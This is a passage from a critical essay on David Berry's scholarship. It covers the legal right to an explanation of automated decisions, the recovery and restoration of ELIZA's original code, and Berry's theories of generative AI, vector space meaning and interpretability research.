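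Berry answers in the notes, but his reply is weak on the law as it stood. He says that their argument depends on a narrow reading of Recital 71, that other scholars dispute it, and that recitals clear up ambiguities in the binding articles. He then quotes, without rebutting it, their view that the right of access covers only how a system functions.

His other answer is that the GDPR raised a legal question but also created a social demand for explanations, which could continue even if courts rejected a legal right to them. There is such a demand, as in the 2019 "algorithmic bill of rights" Berry cites, which called for explanations an average person could understand. But the GDPR may not have created it, because he also describes the new rules as a response to public unease about algorithms. The rules and the demand probably encouraged each other.

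The EU's highest court has since settled much of the legal question in Berry's favour. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a law blog's account of the case, reports that her credit score was in fact good. The central issue was the right of access, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had read narrowly.

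The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise or intelligible explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

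The ruling supports Berry's move away from source code, since the Court of Justice of the European Union did not accept access to the algorithm as a substitute for an explanation. But the Court also suggested that a company might tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Chris Russell, had proposed this kind of "counterfactual" explanation in 2018, and Berry objected that it leaves the algorithm unexplained and makes the individual responsible for getting a better result. In the plumber's case, the counterfactual is that the bank would have lent to her if she had stayed at one address. That is useful to know, but she could not have stopped her landlords from selling. Berry's objection is sound against a bank that offers only the counterfactual, but the Court requires more than that.

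The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly serious effects (*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). A person who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it should matter most when an official or a bank employee makes the decision with a model's help. BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

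Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the Act's amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*. Its practical effect is still uncertain. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their makers must do. For uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, which the National Law Review lists, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it depends on the high-risk category, so a lender could argue that nobody can use it until the rules for that category apply.

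### Whether people can use an explanation

Berry says that explainability assumes every algorithm can be translated into terms people understand. Some enthusiasts may assume this, but a legal right to an explanation does not have to. A law can forbid a bank to use a model it cannot explain, just as a fire code that requires a second exit in every theatre prevents a building without one from being used as a theatre. A bank might be unable to explain GPT-3, but it could well be able to explain a loan model with a few dozen inputs.

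The other assumption, that people can interpret what they hear, is harder to avoid, because an explanation is useless if nobody can follow it. The Court makes the company responsible for using intelligible language, but Berry thinks even a clear explanation may fail because infrasomatization has damaged people's ability to follow it. People might then need visualisation software to understand the explanation, and would depend on another system they could not check.

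This is the least well supported step in the argument. Berry calls his discussion "largely speculative" and gives little evidence that thinking has weakened. He quotes the journalist Nicholas Carr, who wrote in 2008 that he was no longer thinking the way he used to, but this is one person's report about himself. He also cites the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles on different styles of thinking, but a different style need not be a worse one. Stiegler provides a theory of the loss but does not measure it.

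Berry's remaining evidence is Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target voters. He says that the effectiveness of its techniques "remains contested", but later writes that the scandal demonstrated how open to propaganda human reason had become. The scandal cannot demonstrate this if it is unclear whether the techniques worked.

Whether software weakens thinking is an empirical question, as Berry had told Beer. Researchers could give the same flawed explanation of a loan decision to people who rely heavily on predictive software and to people who rarely use it, then see who could find the mistake. They would also have to rule out that people who already find this hard are more likely to choose the software.

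Berry writes in one passage that people's capacity to notice algorithms organising their thoughts is "impaired, if not destroyed". If it were destroyed, his own remedy would fail, because no explanatory public could form. He hopes that practice in asking for explanations might strengthen this capacity, which makes sense only if people still have most of it.

In *The Explainability Turn and Digital Humanities*, a talk for a 2020–21 series at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Berry said that a technological response was "doomed to failure" as long as people understood explainability in narrow technical terms. He proposed understandability instead, drawing on the humanities, where understanding a decision means tracing its causes and interpreting it in its setting, including the interests and assumptions behind it. He gave the idea little more than a paragraph before writing that he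 had no time to take it further, and he did not say who would judge whether an explanation meets the standard.

The plumber would need something like this even if she could reason perfectly. She could follow every line of the bank's letter, check the arithmetic, and still want to know why her landlords' decisions to sell should count against her.

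## From the ELIZA source code to a theory of generative AI

### The search for ELIZA

While Berry was writing about trained models that nobody can read line by line, he was also helping to look for the readable source code of an older AI program, ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, and historians usually call it the first chatbot. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. For example, it could answer "i want a pony" with a question about what getting a pony would mean to the user.

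Weizenbaum's 1966 article described the method and printed the therapist's script but left out the program's code, so other programmers wrote their own versions. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) traces how two of these displaced the original. Bernie Cosell's version spread between universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Jeff Shrager's reached home computer users through a hobbyist magazine in 1977. Weizenbaum had written the original in MAD-SLIP, a language very few programmers can read today, but for about fifty years people assumed he had used Lisp, as Cosell had.

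The search for ELIZA's original source code came out of critical code studies, the study of source code as a cultural text. Mark Marino, who proposed the field in 2006, had wanted to study chatbots this way but could not obtain ELIZA's code. In *Reading ELIZA*, Marino and Berry (2024) recall that Berry led discussions of ELIZA in the field's working group and asked whether anyone had checked Weizenbaum's papers at MIT.

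Berry helped to start the search by passing the idea along when Shrager contacted him in 2021, and Marino had a lead on a particular box. Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, went through the box over a video call. They found the code in the first folder they opened, according to Shrager's web page *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*.

### What the code showed

The program is only 411 lines long, but the team sometimes read just five lines in an hour. Their reading corrected the published record. Weizenbaum's article lists two marks that end a phrase, the full stop and the comma, but the conversation printed in it is possible only if the word "but" also ends a phrase. The team also found handwritten edits on copies of that conversation. Marino and Berry think Weizenbaum polished it for readers, though they do not accuse him of inventing it.

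The code also explained the program's name. Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who takes speech lessons, because users could teach the program to speak better. He hardly mentioned this feature again. In the recovered code, a user can type a plus sign to leave the conversation, add or change rules, and then resume talking. Most later copies lack this feature, so their users could only talk to a therapist whose rules were fixed.

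Berry then asked Rupert Lane, an enthusiast for early operating systems, about running the original. Lane got it working on 21 December 2024, using software that imitates the IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used. The team had to write several missing functions, one of which they worked out from how the rest of the program used it. A single wrong character had also stopped the program from running. The restored ELIZA reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where it lacked features that Weizenbaum described in 1966.

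ELIZA also crashes if a user types "you are 999 today", because it treats the number as an address in the computer's memory. Lane and colleagues left this fault unfixed to keep the program authentic. Berry (2025), in *Digital Ruins and Critical Code Studies*, argues that people who restore software need principles for weighing function against historical accuracy, and suggests borrowing some from building conservation.

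The team had studied the code closely but found the crash only when they ran it. Even a short program in a human-readable language may do things its readers miss. Old software is still easier to read than a modern AI model, but the difference is smaller than calling one readable and the other unreadable suggests.

### *Inventing ELIZA*

The American trade listing for MIT Press's *Inventing ELIZA* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the publication date, a week later than the publisher's Australian listing. The science writer James Gleick reviewed the book in the 5 November issue of *The New York Review of Books*, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026).

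The book's central argument is that ELIZA was a general system and that the therapist, DOCTOR, was only one of the scripts that ran on it. Berry, Ciston and six co-authors (2025) list other scripts for teaching arithmetic, for psychiatric research at a Boston hospital, for discussing a poem and for parodying Richard Nixon. They count at least five versions of the program between 1965 and 1968. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) goes further and argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation, and did not mean to build a chatbot at all.

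The surviving scripts are strong evidence that ELIZA had many uses. The evidence about its most advanced versions is weaker, because their code is still missing and the team had to rely on scripts, reports and user documents. Berry and colleagues blame such losses on computer science's practice of keeping manuals and formal descriptions of algorithms but throwing away printouts and drafts. The "but" rule supports their criticism, since anyone who had only Weizenbaum's description would have got the rule wrong.

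They also say that ELIZA's impressive design inspired Weizenbaum's later criticism of AI. Marino and Berry's article more convincingly attributes the criticism to his shock that people credited such a simple program with intelligence, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. People could have reacted the same way to a much cruder design.

### The algorithmic condition and the Inversion

Berry's theory of generative AI starts from a change in scale. ELIZA's users misread one program, whereas people now live among texts, pictures and songs made by machines. Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, calls this the algorithmic condition, a culture in which computation mediates how people understand the world and machine-made work passes for human work. Printing and photography copied things people had already made, but generative systems produce new things from statistical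 patterns, so their output may have no human original.

Berry calls the turning point the Inversion, a term he takes from YouTube. In 2013, bots made up as much of the site's traffic as people did, and some employees feared that the fraud-detection software would flip and treat human behaviour as fake. Berry extends the idea to culture, where people might come to assume that a work is machine-made until proven otherwise.

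In one of Berry's examples, a fraudster uses software to generate endless ambient tracks, sets up fake accounts to play them, and collects payments from a streaming service without anyone needing to hear the music. Berry cites an estimate that artificial listening made up as much as 10% of streams in 2021, a large share but still far below human listening. He also notes that Meta was removing more than 1.6 billion fake accounts a quarter in 2022, and suggests that synthetic engagement may exceed human engagement. The number of removed accounts cannot establish this, because a removed account may never have posted anything.

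Berry's boldest claim is that constant exposure to machine-made culture makes a person's thinking partly synthetic, a condition he calls post-consciousness. He considers this a deeper problem than what Marxists call "false consciousness", a mistaken view of one's own social position, such as a badly paid worker's belief that wages simply reward merit. His examples of post-consciousness are compulsive use of TikTok and distrust of established sources of truth. Both can be explained without a new kind of consciousness, and novels and television also put other people's words into their audiences' heads. Berry would have to show what changes when the words come from a machine.

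Berry also argues in the article that fakes will lead to inequality if they become hard to spot, because people will pay for services that verify what is real and those who cannot pay will have to guess. He wants communities to build shared methods of verification and alternative social networks.

Berry later decided that the Inversion had conflated three things. In *Inversions and Vectors*, a spring 2026 blog post, he separates them using German terms from Marx. *Umschlag* is the crossing of a threshold, as when most of the pictures in an image library come from machines. *Verkehrung* is a reversal of control, as when an illustrator stops drawing and instead chooses among a model's outputs all day. *Verwandlung* is a change hidden by a familiar appearance, as when the customer sees the same sort of picture as before. The revision is an improvement because a researcher could study each change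 separately, by counting the pictures, interviewing the illustrators and testing the customers.

### AI sprints

Berry also uses these systems for research. In his December 2025 paper *AI Sprints*, he proposes sessions of about one to five days in which a scholar works through material with a language model. The sessions are adapted from the "data sprint", in which programmers and subject specialists work together for a few days. This is quite a change from 2013, when he told an interviewer that he had no wish to be more productive.

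The method came from Berry's attempts to build a program of about 1,000 lines with Google's Gemini. At first he asked it to extract text from complicated documents. It kept producing longer and buggier solutions with upbeat recommendations, and he kept going because it had managed simpler tasks. Berry calls this cognitive delegation, handing over one's judgement along with the work. In a second attempt, he worked out what was wrong, proposed a different approach and had the model write the code. He calls this productive augmentation. As the program grew, Gemini mixed up old and new versions and brought back features he had rejected. Supervising it then took up much of the effort it saved, and Berry calls this extra work cognitive overhead. He expected later models to handle these problems better.

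Delegation is harder to notice in scholarship than in programming, because a bad interpretation doesn't cause a crash as faulty code can. Berry imagines a researcher who asks a model to sort interviews about insecure work into themes. It suggests "financial stress" and "wellbeing". These sound sensible, but they may come from management literature in the model's training data, and they leave out questions about employers' power. Berry calls the underlying illusion the competence effect. ELIZA's users had to overlook its obvious mistakes, whereas a modern model's fluent answers seem to be evidence that it understands.

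Berry's main safeguard is to have the model produce intermediate objects that the researcher can check, such as a table of themes with the excerpts behind each one. He also sensibly advises choosing a theoretical framework before starting and asking for several competing sets of themes. His suggestion to ask the model to explain its criteria is less reliable, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

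Berry acknowledges that the method leaves scholars dependent on companies whose priorities differ from theirs. He also warns that a researcher working alone with a model loses the arguments that human collaborators would have started. Such arguments were common in the ELIZA team's slow weekly readings.

### Meaning as position

In February 2026, Berry began a series of blog posts on what he calls vector theory. In *Vector Theory*, he argues that critics of computing, including himself in his 2011 and 2014 books, developed their ideas for software made of symbols and rules. A language model instead turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in space. One OpenAI system he mentions uses 1,536 numbers for each vector.

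Two numbers are enough to show how a computer compares vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two arrows drawn from zero to each position:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

For (1,2) and (2,1), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. Each arrow has a length of √5, so the lengths multiply to 5 and the similarity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which means the arrows point in roughly the same direction. For (1,2) and (−2,1), the sum is −2 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the arrows are at right angles. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions.

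Directions can also represent relationships. In a well-known result, researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and got a vector close to "queen". With made-up two-number vectors, if "man" is (1,0), "woman" is (1,1) and "king" is (3,0), the result is (3,1), where "queen" would be.

Berry concludes that a word's meaning in these systems is its position relative to other words. "Justice", for example, gets its meaning from its distance from "fairness", "law" and "revenge". These distances come from the training text, so a model trained on news reports may place "Iranian" close to "terrorism" and "sanctions" even though no engineer decided that it should. This is the strongest part of the theory because it explains how prejudice can enter a system that has no prejudiced rules.

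Berry's argument about truth is weaker. He says these systems treat ideas that point in similar directions as compatible, or "true" relative to each other, although he adds that truth itself is something else. But cosine similarity measures whether words occur in related contexts. Berry's own example in *The Vector Medium*, a March 2026 post, counts against his claim. He says "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" would lie close together, although the two ideas conflict. If so, closeness shows a shared topic and is little evidence of agreement.

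Berry takes the example to show that the model flattens the argument between Hegel and Marx. That does not follow either, because one similarity score cannot show what the whole system can distinguish. A language model passes its vectors through many further layers before it produces a word, and it can usually explain how the two philosophers differed.

In *What is Vector Space?*, Berry suggests a physical reason why models might lose distinctions between concepts. Engineers often store each number in a model to only two or three significant digits, which saves memory for larger models. Berry thinks this rounding blurs neighbouring concepts, such as "solidarity" and "compliance", in favour of the more common usage, an effect he calls vector conformism. But a distinction can be spread across thousands of numbers and survive a little rounding in each. Berry considers the training data and training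 goal more important causes, which seems right.

### Who owns the space

The trained model contains what Berry calls a manifold, the learned region of the space where positions have meaning. An image model's manifold has no gap between "cat" and "dog", so the model can produce the creatures in between, which Berry calls "dats" and "cogs". For Berry, making something new means travelling to a position that already exists.

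Berry concludes that the medium itself has become private property. Anyone may write a web page or store a picture as binary numbers, because the standards are open, but training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and most of them charge for access. In the *Libre Culture Manifesto*, he and Moss had complained about the owners of distribution. He now thinks that companies own the space in which meaning takes shape.

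The comparison is slightly uneven, because the mathematics of vectors is as open as the standards of the web, while a trained model is more like a giant private database. Even so, Berry is right that anyone who wants to use a leading model usually has to accept its owner's terms. He is less persuasive about models whose makers publish the trained weights, such as Meta's Llama. He calls this openness revocable, but a company cannot easily take back millions of downloaded copies. It can, however, keep its next model private, and it still has the training data and the means to make another model.

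Berry finds a deeper link with capitalism in the work of the economist and critical theorist Alfred Sohn-Rethel. Sohn-Rethel argued that people learned to think abstractly through trade, because pricing a coat and a roll of linen means ignoring everything that makes them different. In *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*, Berry argues that a model treats words the same way when it gives them all coordinates in one space, although nobody is buying or selling.

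Berry finds evidence for the connection in a 1977 doctoral thesis on computer vision by Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the founders of modern AI. Hinton needed a common measure for competing guesses about an image, and chose probability. He compared this problem to Marx's question of how different goods can have prices. Berry infers that the logic of the market was built into the design. But statisticians were comparing hypotheses by probability long before 1977, so the thesis shows that Hinton found the analogy helpful, not that the mathematics depends on markets.

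The media scholars Leonardo Impett and Fabian Offert had discovered the passage. They had independently reached a diagnosis similar to Berry's, and after reading *Vector Theory* they sent him an early copy of their book *Vector Media*. They point out that different companies' models use incompatible spaces, so the same word has different coordinates in each. Berry replies that the models still belong to one medium because they all work by the same operations, and that incompatible picture formats did not make digital media plural either. Impett also commented on a draft, and in a note Berry concedes that his account of how models compress culture is a theoretical abstraction that real systems complicate.

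### Safety work and the unreadable model

Berry's view of AI safety work comes from this argument about ownership. Companies commonly adjust a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Berry reads this as closing off parts of the manifold. He writes that a system that moved freely between all possible outputs "cannot be productised, cannot be made safe, cannot be sold", and argues that this is why poorly paid workers teach it to produce a cat but not a "dat".

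Berry mentions safety in that sentence, but his explanation is almost entirely about sales. Safety and sales can conflict. When a model refuses to help make a poison, the company turns down a paying customer's request, and the public has reason to want the refusal whatever the company's motive. The "dat" is also a poor example, since image generators will draw a cross between a cat and a dog for anyone who asks. Berry makes a stronger case about the labour and about companies deciding which answers count as good.

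He is also suspicious of mechanistic interpretability, research into what a neural network's internal parts compute. Berry calls Anthropic's or Google's research on its own models "capital developing better instrumentation for its own infrastructure", whether or not the company says it has a safety mission. He leaves open whether the research could one day make models accountable. *Vector Theory* takes no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The "attractor" in *What is Vector Space?* is a dense region that pulls words towards their common meaning. It is unrelated to the "bliss attractor", the spiritual talk that some chatbots drift into when they converse with each other.

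Berry doubts that interpretability research can succeed. In *Vector Theory* he calls the opacity of generative AI models "ontological", meaning that it is part of what they are and no research could remove it. In his view, there is no hidden code to recover. Yet in a note to the same post he says that the models resist description in symbols "for now", which suggests that the gap in knowledge may be temporary.

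Some results already count against the stronger claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines how a Claude model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that internal patterns representing Texas linked the question to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found patterns that register whether the model recognises a name, and showed that when these misfire, the model can invent facts about an unfamiliar person. Recognising a name falls short of verifying a fact, but it is more than Berry allowed when he wrote that a model has no way to tell verified facts from words that often occur together.

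The same researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what was happening. This fits Berry's remark that interpretability research tends to find isolated circuits rather than a model's knowledge as a whole. He is also right that no line in the model states that Dallas is in Texas, but the lack of a readable text does not rule out an explanation. Physiologists can explain how the human heart pumps blood, although nobody wrote the heart in symbols.

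Whether opacity is ontological matters for Berry's earlier work, because explanatory publics need something to examine. A permanently opaque model would still be partly understandable, since citizens could ask who trained it, on what data and for whose profit, but they could not find out why a particular person was refused a loan. In 2025 Berry was still calling for explainability to be "retooled" for democratic use, which assumes that explanations are possible. If opacity were ontological, a bank could cite Berry to justify telling a rejected applicant that there was nothing to explain.
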